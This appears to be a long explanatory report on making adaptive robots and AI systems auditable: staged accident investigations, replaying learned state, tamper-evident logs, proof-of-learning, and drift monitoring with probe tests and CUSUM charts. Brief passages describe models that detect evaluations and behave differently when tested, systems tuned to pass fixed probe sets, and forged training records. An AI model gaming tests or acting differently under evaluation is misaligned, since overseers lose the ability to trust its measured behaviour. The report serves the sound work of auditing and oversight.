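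The third case involved an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a worker wears to lift loads. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. The company Tribonix supplied the device, and volunteers acted out the case in Bristol in February 2024.

The recorder saved twelve values every second. Four were electrical signals from the wearer's biceps and triceps, and two were the resulting commands to the elbow motors. The other six gave the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. A small computer in the exoskeleton collected the values and sent them by Bluetooth to a laptop.

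In the story, Paul, a warehouse worker who wears an exoskeleton, argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike accuses Paul of pushing him with the exoskeleton's extra strength. Paul denies it and goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice. A box then falls on his face, and he later says the exoskeleton had stopped responding to his movements.

On the day, an unplanned fault kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log. The remaining data showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike. Without the muscle signals, the investigators had low confidence in their conclusion about this accident.

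The investigators were highly confident about the second accident. All the values in the log went to zero when Paul fell, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. Paul's account fitted this conclusion, as did the paramedic's difficulty in moving his stiffened arm. The organisers had in fact disconnected the power as part of the scenario.

The paper calls the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss, but the discussion afterwards showed that they could also mean a fault in the recorder. The paper therefore recommends a heartbeat, a regular entry showing that the robot is switched on and working. An adaptive robot would need something similar for its learning, because an empty list of changes could mean either that nothing had changed or that the recorder had missed a change.

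The investigators also found the log hard to interpret. They had no exoskeleton expert on the team and wanted software that could plot the data over time or play them back as an animation. They thought they should have read the log before interviewing the witnesses, to ask better questions. But they also saw a risk in doing so, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

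### How far the evidence goes

The staged accidents show that people can use a robot's log together with testimony to find a cause in a realistic setting, but there were too few to show how often this would work. Each was a role play with two investigators. The exoskeleton investigation took a day, whereas a real one would take weeks or months. The team piloted the care-robot case and held a dress rehearsal of the robot-dog case, but reports no second run of the exoskeleton case. An exact repeat might be impossible anyway. Webb and colleagues expected a recorder's data to differ even between identical scenarios, because a robot's actions depend on how the people around it behave.

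The investigators were also unusually well placed. Winfield (2024) reports in *New paper* that Carl Macrae, an authority on accident investigation in aviation and healthcare, led the investigation in all three simulations. The organisers did not brief investigators on the scenarios, but Macrae co-authored the published analysis of the Rose case, on which the care-robot accident was based, so he could have had some idea what to look for in that simulation. He also co-authored the 2020 plan, which had said that no project researcher would join the investigating team.

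The most serious limitation for adaptive robots is that none of these cases involved learned behaviour. The exoskeleton's power cut appeared in the log at the moment of the accident, but the skipped evening check would not have. A useful test, which RoboTIPS did not run, would let a robot learn from one person for several weeks before the staged accident, then give investigators only what the draft's recorder had kept.

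The draft standard seems to have stalled. Winfield promised further versions in 2022, and RoboTIPS presented the standard to policymakers at a parliamentary round table, as the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots* describes. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) still called it a draft specification. The project's news page has entries up to March 2025, but none announces a second version.

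There is also little sign of commercial use. Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Robot Ethics* lists five industry partners, among them Consequential Robotics and Open Bionics, and the project had planned for its partners to try the recorder. The exoskeleton is the clearest case of a company's machine carrying one, but that recorder was built for an experiment. A manufacturer could have adopted the draft without telling anyone, since using an open standard requires no permission. As Winfield and his co-authors wrote of the Rose case, without a common recorder investigators would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong, and the manufacturer might not have kept the data they needed.

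## How can the learned state be preserved so that a past decision can be replayed?

An investigator who wants to replay the care robot's decision to stay on its dock needs its learned state from the evening of the fall. The ethical black box would not have recorded that state. The manufacturer could have saved the whole state every night, saved only what differed from a fixed base model, or logged the learning in enough detail for engineers to rebuild the state later.

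### Full snapshots

To take a full snapshot, the robot stops learning at a set time and copies its weights, adapters, memories, user profiles and settings to a file. It computes a fingerprint of the file and attaches that fingerprint to every action it logs from then on. After an accident, the investigator looks up the fingerprint logged with the disputed action, loads the matching file onto a test computer and feeds in the recorded inputs.

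In the invented home, the file from the morning of the fall would still contain the score of 0.18, whatever the robot learned afterwards.

A nightly snapshot is exact only if the robot's learned state stays fixed until the next one. A manufacturer can arrange this by having the robot collect experience during the day and learn from it only at night, just before the snapshot. If the robot also writes notes to its memory all day, it needs a running log of those notes.

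A nightly copy of a policy with 3 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 6 GB, or about 2.2 TB over a year. One robot's copies for a year would fit on an ordinary hard disk, but a fleet of 1,000 robots would produce about 2.2 petabytes.

Replaying a decision takes less information than replaying the learning that led to it. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for checking companies that train models on behalf of clients. To resume training exactly, the auditor needs the weights, the position in the training data, the position in the schedule of settings, the state of the random-number generator and the state of the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights). If any of these is missing, repeated training can take a different path even if the saved weights look right. AdamW, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight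 it trains. Storing these averages at two bytes per number would increase the nightly snapshot from 6 GB to 18 GB.

### A base model and its differences

If the robot trains only an adapter, most of the 6 GB is the same every night. LoRA, a widely used kind of adapter, leaves a large table of weights, W₀, unchanged and adds a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × B × A

A and B are two thin tables that the robot trains, r is their width, and α is a fixed scaling factor. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, A and B together contain 65,536.

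The manufacturer stores the base model once and the adapter every night. An adapter with 20 million weights takes up 40 MB a night, or about 15 GB a year. To restore the model from a particular night, engineers load the base model and add that night's adapter. If the robot keeps a text memory, it logs each note it adds, changes or deletes, and engineers rebuild the memory by applying the entries up to the moment they want to examine. Twenty notes a day of 250 characters each come to less than 2 MB a year.

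An adapter is useless without the exact base model it corrects, so the manufacturer has to keep every base model it ships. The storage saving also shrinks as learning changes more of the weights, because even a tiny change to a weight means storing it again. The 16 two-armed robots updated only the movement part of their policy, so storing their changed weights would have taken less space than a full snapshot but probably much more than a typical adapter.

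### A log for rebuilding the state

Training is a computation, so repeating it from the same starting point with the same inputs should produce the same weights. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) built a log that makes this possible. Its purpose was to remove chosen data from a language model by repeating the training without that data, but it can also reproduce the original model.

The training log has a 32-byte entry for each small batch of examples. Each entry holds the random seed, the learning rate (which sets how large each adjustment is), the step number, the batch size, a marker for when the weights change, and two check codes. A separate list gives the order of the examples. To rebuild a past state, engineers load a saved starting point and run the same examples through the model in the same order with the same settings.

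For a model with 2.8 billion weights, the log and the list together took up 4.1 MB, compared with 11.1 GB for one saved starting point. Repeating the training reproduced every weight and the optimiser's state bit for bit. It took 3,192 seconds, and the original training took 3,183. If a robot trained for an hour every night, engineers would need about 15 days of computing to rebuild its state after a year. Monthly snapshots would reduce that to 31 hours at most.

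Repeating a training run exactly requires preparation. X used a single graphics chip, fixed the software versions and switched on settings that force the chip to calculate in a repeatable way. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found that training with the same seed did not give identical weights under the default settings. The repeatable mode did give identical weights, with no drawback in those small experiments, but training in that mode diverged from training under the default settings in the first steps. An investigator therefore can't use the mode to recover a state that the robot reached under the default settings, so the manufacturer has to switch it on before the robot starts learning.

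The 4.1 MB also leaves out the training examples. Camera pictures saved at the rate suggested in the draft black box standard would take up almost 1 TB a year, far more than the 15 GB of adapters. If the woman later had some of the pictures deleted, engineers could no longer rebuild the state the robot was in when it acted. X's method would instead give them the state the robot would have reached without those pictures.

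The table compares the methods for the 3-billion-weight policy. The last row assumes 1,000 training examples a night and about 200 bytes per example, the same size as in X's log.

| Method | Each night | Each year | What else the manufacturer must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | 6 GB | 2.2 TB | nothing more of the learned state |
| Adapter | 40 MB | 15 GB | every base model, at 6 GB each |
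| Text memory | 5 KB | under 2 MB | the model that reads the memory |
| Rebuild log | 0.2 MB | 74 MB | all training examples and a starting snapshot |

For a home robot, nightly adapters and a memory log look like the best choice. They are small and quick to restore, and they don't require keeping years of pictures from inside someone's home. They would also give an investigator a dated series of states to search for the change that affected the decision.

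### Why might a replay give a different answer?

Even with the right learned state, the test computer may choose a different action from the robot's, partly because of rounding. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the computer rounds the first sum. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

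Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows how such differences can grow. The researchers gave a language model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

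The researchers traced the differences to how servers group requests from different customers into batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added, so one customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is. With routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the repeatable setup took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

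The slowdown can be much larger. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that fixed-order routines reduced the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74%. Their method keeps the faster routines but pads every batch to the same size when the model is generating text. It produced 15% to 324% more text than the fixed-order routines in the same time. In a test with 32 prompts on each of three models, the answers were the same whether a prompt ran alone or in a batch, although each answer was at most eight tokens long. On a nearly idle server, the method can be slower than the fixed-order routines because it wastes so much work on padding.

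A provider might want repeatable answers for care robots but not for its other customers. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for a repeatable answer could slow a whole batch of 11 requests by 56%. The paper's alternative method generates text quickly, checks it with a repeatable routine and redoes any part that differs. The extra work is done mainly for the requests that need repeatable answers.

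Batching matters most for robots that get their actions from a shared server, as the 96 robots in the fleet experiment did. A robot that runs its own model usually handles one request at a time, so its results should be easier to repeat, at least on the same hardware.

Different hardware can also prevent an exact replay. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, where one machine repeats its own result, from reproducibility, where different machines agree exactly. Most machine-learning software offers only determinism. An investigator who examines a five-year-old robot may therefore need the same model of chip and the same software, so the manufacturer would be wise to keep a working computer of each type it has sold. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists many details to record for an exact replay, including the versions of the model and drivers,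 the number of chips, the batch settings and the contents of temporary memory. Even a complete record doesn't guarantee a match, but it helps engineers find out why a replay failed.

Many systems also choose at random among likely actions. Saving the random seed may not be enough to replay the choice. Donaghy and colleagues point out that the same seed produces different numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip. It is safer to log the numbers themselves.

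Timing can also change a decision. If a picture reached the robot's controller a tenth of a second late, the robot acted on the previous picture, and a replay that supplies the newer one tests a different decision. The log therefore needs to record both when the sensor produced each input and when it reached the controller.

The inputs needed to replay a decision often no longer exist. A robot may use 30 pictures a second to steer its arm but save only one every ten seconds. If the replayed robot turns left where the original turned right, the later recorded pictures also show the wrong part of the room. An investigator can therefore use recorded inputs to test one decision at a time, but needs a simulator to follow a different course of action.

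Some robots also rely on a language model that another company runs in the cloud. The robot's manufacturer can't take a snapshot of that model, and the provider may change or retire it. The manufacturer can log every request and answer, then use the recorded answers in a replay instead of requesting new ones. This lets an investigator test the rest of the robot, but not examine why the cloud model answered as it did.

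An investigator doesn't always need a replay to match the original exactly. If the robot skips the evening check in 990 out of 1,000 replays, the learned state clearly favoured skipping it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) proposes first replaying a decision with nothing changed, to measure how much the results vary. If the robot skips the check in 97% to 100% of unchanged replays, and in 98% of replays after the investigator deletes one memory, the deletion has had no measurable effect. The proposal is a specification that nobody has yet run on a language model.

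### How can an auditor tell whether someone has altered the records?

The manufacturer usually holds the records that might show it was at fault. A hash chain makes later changes to those records visible. A hash function computes a short code from each entry, as the draft standard's checksum does, but in a chain each code also depends on the previous entry's code.

The care robot's score was 0.72 after the first dismissal, 0.65 after the second and 0.58 after the third. A toy hash function multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the score in hundredths, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new code. Starting from a code of 1, the first calculation is 31 × 1 + 72 = 103, which leaves a remainder of 6. The second is 31 × 6 + 65 = 251, which leaves 57.

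| Entry | Recorded score | Original code | Code if someone changes the first score to 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 57 | 76 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 79 | 86 |

Changing the first score changes every later code. The toy function has only 97 possible codes, so a forger could easily find another score with the same code. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same code.

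However, a manufacturer that controls the whole log could change the first score, recalculate all the codes and present a chain that looks perfect, or it could cut off the last entries. To prevent this, the robot can send its latest code every night to an outside party, such as a timestamping service or a regulator, which never needs to see the entries. If that party received the code 79, a rewritten chain that ends in 86 will not match.

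A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one entry without seeing the others. The system hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the resulting codes in pairs until a single code, called the root, remains. To show that an entry belongs to the tree, the manufacturer supplies the neighbouring code at each level, which takes 10 codes for 1,024 entries and 20 for a million. The manufacturer could prove that the entry for one evening is unchanged without revealing what the woman did on any other evening.

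None of these methods shows that an entry was true when the robot wrote it. If the microphone was faulty and the robot logged an answered visit as a dismissal, the chain would protect the incorrect entry. The methods also don't show that the log is complete, because a manufacturer could leave out an event before computing any code. Numbering the entries exposes a missing event only if that event received a number. An outside timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time, but someone could have written it days after the event.

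### Can a manufacturer prove how its system learned?

An auditor can check whether a training record is true by repeating some of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for this, originally to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer saves the weights at intervals and records which examples it used in between. A verifier chooses some of the intervals, repeats their training steps and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Because different hardware gives slightly different results, the verifier accepts a small mismatch. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as training the model.

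*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) refuted that claim within the year by showing that a forger could invent intermediate weights and then adjust the training data until each invented step fell within the permitted mismatch. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found that earlier forgeries were hard to reproduce or worked only against weakened versions of the check, and presented new ones that worked under many settings with a fraction of the computation. All seven people who wrote the original proposal also worked on this second paper, which concluded that a provably robust version would require a better understanding of how deep learning works.

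Newer systems avoid the permitted mismatch by making training exactly repeatable. In Xia and colleagues' system, the trainer seals its records with hashes before the auditor chooses which steps to repeat, so the trainer can't know in advance which steps will be checked. The researchers planted three deceptions in a 100-step training run of a model with 7 billion weights. A random audit caught one of them, a step that reported no change in the weights when repeating it showed a change. The audit stopped at this first mismatch after 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Separate checks aimed at the other two caught them as well.

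Random checks can easily miss a rare deception. If k of N steps are false and the auditor chooses s steps at random, the chance of choosing at least one false step is:

1 − C(N − k, s) ÷ C(N, s)

C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N. With 200 steps and ten checks, the chance of catching at least one false step is 5% if there is one and 41% if there are ten. Repeating the steps that lead up to a chosen one can raise these chances.

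Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by concentrating on steps with unusual figures. This shortened audits by 49% and 67% in two tests with a false learning rate, but lengthened them by 38% when the trainer had skipped updates, because skipped updates did not stand out. The researchers also used their knowledge of the planted deceptions to decide how many checks to make, which a real auditor could not do. If the robot's behaviour changed in one week, an accident investigator can repeat all of that week's training instead of relying on chance.

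Making training exactly repeatable made it 13% to 50% slower for the 7-billion-parameter model, depending on the length of the text. Almost all of the slowdown came from forcing the chips to calculate in a fixed way, and hashing the records added less than 1%.

Donaghy and colleagues went further and made training repeatable across different hardware. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights and published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. They also released software that can repeat any step on an ordinary processor or graphics chip. No ordinary computer could repeat the whole run, but many people can each check a few steps. Training was about five times slower than with standard optimised software.

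All these demonstrations of exact repetition used language models. Repeating the training of a small adapter on one robot's computer should be easier, because there is only one machine to control. The auditor would still have to see the training data, which for a care robot could include video from a bedroom. Xia and colleagues describe other systems that use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify a calculation without seeing the private data behind it, but producing the proofs takes extra computation.

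### Recording approvals and individual examples

An investigator may also want to know who approved a change, or which experience contributed to it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording technical events and human decisions in one log. Technical events include the start of training, test results, deployments and changes of settings. Human decisions include approvals and exceptions to the usual rules, each recorded with the name of the person responsible and the reason.

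The team built an open-source library that writes these events to a SHA-256 hash chain. A checking function recalculates the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match. The library connects to common training software with a few lines of code, and managers can enter their approvals without programming. The paper describes the overhead as modest but reports no measurements. It also states that a sequence of events doesn't show that one caused another.

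For the care robot, such a log could show who set the cut-off at 0.2 and who approved letting a preference disable a safety function. It would not show that the woman had dismissed fourteen visits unless the manufacturer also logged each visit as an event.

Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, work at that finer level. Their system, FG-Trac, records when training used each example and for what purpose. It also estimates how much one example, s, contributed to the model's output for another, d:

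contribution = Σ ∇ℓ(θ, d) · ∇ℓ(θ, s)

The sum runs over several saved versions of the weights, θ. Each ∇ℓ is a gradient, a list of the small changes to the weights that would most increase the error on that example. If the two lists point in similar directions, learning from s also reduced the error on d, and the contribution is positive. In a test, a photograph of a deer contributed between 8.85 and 12.14 to the results for the deer photographs it helped most, and about −1.6 to the results for some photographs of frogs, cats and horses.

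FG-Trac combines the records in a Merkle tree and places the root on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to rewrite. With a small image classifier, each pass through the training data took less than 2% longer, and accuracy barely changed. The log reached about 1.2 GB after 100 passes. With two brain-scan classifiers that were more complex, each pass took 2.5 and 2.9 times as long. Making predictions took no longer in practice, so a robot that trained at night might not react any more slowly during the day.

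In the invented home, records like these might connect the skipped check to the fourteen dismissals. But they would depend on the manufacturer's honesty, because Chen and colleagues don't address operators who deliberately bypass the logging. The contribution figures are also estimates. An investigator can use the Merkle root to check that nobody has changed them, but would have to repeat the training without the dismissals to learn whether they stopped the visits.

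## How can monitoring notice that behaviour has changed?

Snapshots and logs help after an accident, but a monitor might prevent one. In the invented home, three weeks passed between the robot's last evening check and the woman's fall, and a monitor could have warned her daughter during that time.

### What has drifted?

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, in the right answers, or in the system's own behaviour. Any of these can make a robot fail more often, but each produces different evidence.

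If a new armchair hides part of the floor from the camera, the robot's inputs change. A monitor can detect this by comparing this week's sensor data, such as the share of each picture that shows open floor, with data from an earlier period. This comparison doesn't require anyone to judge whether the robot acted correctly. But many input changes are harmless, and a Christmas tree might set off the same warning.

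The right response can change while the inputs look the same. Suppose the woman used to nap on the carpet after lunch, but since an illness she lies there only when she has collapsed. The robot gets the same pictures and responds as it always did, but that response is now wrong. Only evidence about outcomes, such as a carer's report or a press of her alarm pendant, can reveal this. Rao and colleagues cite research that found such evidence is often late, expensive or missing once a system is in use.

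An engineer can check whether the robot's own behaviour has changed by replaying the same recorded inputs on the old and new versions and comparing their responses. If the responses match and the sensor data look normal, but failures are rising, what counts as a correct response has probably changed.

In an adaptive system, one kind of drift can lead to another. The moved armchair might cause false alarms, the woman would dismiss them, and the robot would learn to ignore falls in that corner. Moving the armchair back would then not restore the old behaviour.

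### Probe tests after every update

A probe test periodically gives the system the same set of situations to check whether its responses have changed. For the care robot, one probe could be a recording from nine in the evening with the woman in her bedroom. After each night's learning, software would copy the learned state, switch off learning in the copy, run the probes on it and compare the results with those from earlier nights. After the fourteenth dismissal, the copy would choose to stay on its dock for the first time, and the monitor could send a warning the next morning.

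That robot always makes the same choice from the same state, so one run of each probe is enough. If a robot chooses partly at random, the monitor has to run each probe several times and compare how often each response occurs. Tests also have to keep up with updates. The 16 two-armed robots in the fleet experiment received new weights too often for physical tests of every version to be practical, so a manufacturer would need to test each version on recorded or simulated situations.

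A probe set covers only a small part of what a robot may meet. Suppose an update spoils the robot's response to 1% of situations. A set of 100 situations chosen at random has a 63% chance of including at least one affected situation, and a set of 300 has a 95% chance. If the update spoils the response to a rare emergency, random selection will probably miss it, so the manufacturer has to include emergencies deliberately.

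The tests can also change what the system learns. If a technician made the live robot perform one evening check and answered its question, the score would rise from 0.18 to 0.26, above the cut-off of 0.2, and the robot would resume its visits. The test would have fixed the fault before anyone recorded it. Testing a copy avoids this problem.

A manufacturer might also tune its product to pass the probes, deliberately or not. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, warn that a provider could optimise for a fixed set of questions while behaviour drifts outside that set. They suggest changing the questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret. They expect either measure to reduce the problem but not remove it.

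Some systems behave differently when tested. Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected an evaluation, so they may act differently in ordinary use. The company that runs a model could also recognise the test questions and answer them with a better version. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of online language models designed to avoid recognisable patterns for this reason. The best way to disguise tests of a home robot is probably to draw them from recordings of ordinary evenings.

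### Counting failures with a CUSUM

A monitor should also track how often the robot fails in real use, because probes miss some changes. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, tracks this rate in a single running score. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, and hospitals often use it to follow surgeons' results, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes.

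Suppose the robot normally fails in 1% of interactions (p₀) and the manufacturer wants to know if the rate rises to 2% (p₁). After every interaction, the monitor calculates:

new score = max(0, old score + weight)

weight after a failure = ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) = ln(0.02 ÷ 0.01) = 0.693

weight after a success = ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)) = ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99) = −0.0102

Each weight is the natural logarithm of the result's probability at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. A failure is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, so it adds a lot to the score. A success is only slightly less likely at 2%, so it subtracts a little. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, here 4.

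The score never falls below zero. If it could, a year of normal service at ten interactions a day would lower it to about −11, and new failures would have to offset that drop before they could trigger an alarm.

The table shows what would happen if failures came at perfectly regular intervals, starting with the first interaction.

| Failures | Net change from one failure to the next | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
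| Every 100 interactions (1%) | the score returns to zero each time | never |
| Every 50 interactions (2%) | +0.20 | at interaction 851 |
| Every 25 interactions (4%) | +0.45 | at interaction 201 |

In practice, failures occur irregularly. Several close together by chance can trigger an alarm when nothing has changed, and a chance gap between failures can delay the alarm after a real change. The manufacturer therefore needs to know how long, on average, the monitoring takes to detect a real change and how long it runs before a false alarm.

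At a failure rate of 2%, the average weight per interaction is 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102, or about +0.00391. At 1%, it is about −0.00312. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) explains how to get from such averages to waiting times using Wald's identity, which states that the expected sum of the weights equals the average weight multiplied by the expected number of interactions.

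When the alarm comes, the score is the sum of all the weights plus whatever the monitor added by stopping the score at zero. If we assume that the score lands exactly on the threshold h, those additions average 1 − e⁻ʰ after a real change and eʰ − 1 when nothing has changed. Solving for the number of interactions gives:

time to detect a real change ≈ (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) ÷ 0.00391

time to a false alarm ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) ÷ 0.00312

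With h = 4, the CUSUM detects a real change after about 770 interactions and raises a false alarm about once every 15,900. For one robot with ten interactions a day, that means about 77 days to detect the change and more than four years between false alarms. The fixed-sample calculation needs a similar number of interactions, 790, but it requires someone to guess when the change began, and the CUSUM doesn't.

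Both figures are somewhat too low because each failure adds 0.693 to the score, so the score usually overshoots 4 instead of landing exactly on it. *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) notes that ignoring this overshoot can greatly underestimate the time between false alarms in a similar detector.

The time to detect a change can also vary widely around the average. *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data* (Crowder, 2023) describes a CUSUM that Sandia National Laboratories designed for an electronic part in the US nuclear security programme. About 0.5% of the parts normally fail inspection. In simulations where the failure rate rose to 1%, half of the alarms came within 881 parts, but 5% came within 172 and another 5% took more than 3,500. If each part were instead an interaction with a learning system,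 at ten interactions a day, that range would run from 17 days to almost a year.

With Crowder's settings, the chart raises an alarm after four failures in about 95 parts. When he applied it to past production data, it flagged four failures within 61 parts, around part 1,800. The problem did not last, and the overall failure rate was only 0.2%. The factory then adopted the chart for ongoing production.

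Updating the score after every interaction instead of once a week helps detect changes. Reynolds and Stoumbos showed in 1999 that a CUSUM updated after every item detects a change substantially faster than the traditional chart, which groups items into samples and plots each sample's failure rate. The item-by-item CUSUM also does better than a CUSUM applied to grouped samples.

All this depends on what the monitor counts as a failure. If it counted every missed evening check, six misses in a row would raise the score to 4.16, and the alarm would sound about two weeks before the woman fell. A second CUSUM tuned to a rise from 1% to 50% would sound the alarm on the second missed evening. But if the manufacturer counted a skipped check as successful personalisation, neither detector would sound an alarm.

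### False alarms across a fleet

A false alarm every four years is a small burden for one household. But a manufacturer with 10,000 such robots would get about six a day, because the fleet has 100,000 interactions a day and one false alarm for every 15,900 interactions. If 100 homes really changed each year and the monitor detected them all, only about one alarm in 24 would be real. Staff might start to dismiss the alarms as readily as clinicians dismiss drug warnings.

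The manufacturer can raise the threshold, but then each robot's monitor takes longer to detect a real change.

| Threshold | Days to detect a real change in one home | False alarms across 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77 | about six a day |
| 6 | 128 | about four every five days |
| 9 | 204 | one every 26 days |

Raising the threshold by one point makes false alarms nearly three times rarer but adds about 26 days to the detection time. *Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process* (2025) gives methods for choosing thresholds that limit the chance of any false alarm across many detectors. These methods let a manufacturer balance false alarms against detection time more precisely, but a higher threshold still delays detection.

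Pooling the results from all the robots works very well if a faulty update reaches the whole fleet. If the robots worked evenly around the clock, a pooled CUSUM would receive 770 interactions in about 11 minutes. If the manufacturer raised the threshold to 12, the pooled detector would give a false alarm about once in 17 months and still detect a doubled failure rate within about 40 minutes.

Pooling results across the fleet would not reveal a problem with the woman's robot. If her robot began to fail in half of its interactions, the fleet would have about five more failures a day than its usual 1,000. The daily total varies by about 30 through chance alone, so nobody would notice. The pooled score starts to climb steadily only when the fleet's failure rate passes 1.44%, which would require more than 4,400 homes to double their failure rates.

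A manufacturer therefore needs both a pooled detector and one for each home. The pooled detector can be set to detect small changes after updates. The home detector, with a high threshold, can be set to detect large changes in the few functions that protect the user. Even at a threshold of 9, it will raise an alarm quickly if a safety function stops altogether, because 13 misses in a row are enough for the CUSUM tuned to 2%, and three for the one tuned to 50%.

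### Adaptive windows and continuous checking

Wang and Xie point out that a CUSUM performs best only if its designer knows the distributions before and after the change. In the worked example, a rise from 1% to 1.3% would make the score fall on average, so the monitor might run for years without a justified alarm. One remedy is to run several CUSUMs at once, each tuned to a different change.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids the need to specify the rates. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. It keeps a window of past results and, as new ones arrive, tries many ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the failure rates of the two parts differ by more than ε, it reports a change and drops the older results. The basic rule is:

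ε = √(ln(4n ÷ δ) ÷ 2m), where 1 ÷ m = 1 ÷ n₀ + 1 ÷ n₁

The older part of the window contains n₀ results and the newer part n₁, for a total of n, and δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm at each check. The window grows while nothing changes, which makes the detector more sensitive, and shrinks after a change so that old results don't distort the new rate.

Suppose the robot has skipped two evening checks out of 200 and then stops coming. With δ = 0.002, ADWIN would report the change on the seventh missed evening. But to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, the basic rule would need more than 100,000 results on each side of the cut, and one home would take 27 years to produce 100,000 interactions. A refined rule that uses the variance of the results needs far fewer, but still thousands. In a single home, ADWIN is therefore suited to large changes.

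Repeating an ordinary statistical test also increases the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has that risk each time someone uses it, so an engineer who applied it to fresh data every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *E-detectors* (2022) presents methods whose guarantee on false alarms holds however often someone checks the data.

One member of this family uses an older procedure named after Shiryaev and Roberts. Imagine that a gambler places a new one-dollar bet before every interaction and leaves all earlier winnings on the table. A failure doubles the whole amount, and a success multiplies it by 0.98 ÷ 0.99:

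new total = (old total + 1) × 2 after a failure

new total = (old total + 1) × 0.98 ÷ 0.99 after a success

If the robot fails 1% of the time, the bets are fair, so the gambler's expected total equals the money staked, which is one dollar per interaction. If the monitor raises an alarm only when the total reaches 15,900 dollars, the gambler will on average have staked at least that much by then, so false alarms come at least 15,900 interactions apart on average.

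This argument holds as long as the chance of failure never exceeds 1%, whatever happened in earlier interactions, so the interactions don't have to be independent. That is useful in a home, where one bad morning can affect the rest of the day. The 15,900 interactions for the CUSUM came from an approximation that assumes independence. Wang and Xie prove a minimum of eʰ for the CUSUM, which is only 55 interactions at a threshold of h = 4.

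### When another company changes the model

The behaviour of a robot that plans its actions with an online language model can change even when its manufacturer has changed nothing. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a "silent update" if it materially affects users but the model's provider doesn't disclose it. They scored nine model providers on how well they document changes after release. The average was 16.4 out of 37, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

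All nine providers offer dated or numbered model versions, and seven publish safety measurements. But none lets outsiders verify that the model answering their requests is the one in the published safety tests. Only two flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. Six have terms of service that restrict or could discourage benchmarking.

A model can change while its name stays the same. The name deepseek-chat referred to ten documented releases over 19 months. But Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a fingerprint of its contents, so customers can later check that they are still using the version they tested.

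The scores measure what providers disclose, not how often their models change. One person assigned them, although a co-author then checked the evidence. A customer has to test a model to find out whether it has changed.

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew attention to the problem by comparing versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Their method needed thousands of questions, and OpenAI had openly labelled the versions as different. Newer tests cost much less to run and are designed to detect unannounced changes.

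*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that detects changes in a model by sending it the single letter "x" and asking for one token in reply. The test uses the log probabilities that some providers return for the most likely tokens, which show how strongly the model favoured each one. These values vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages over many requests. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods.

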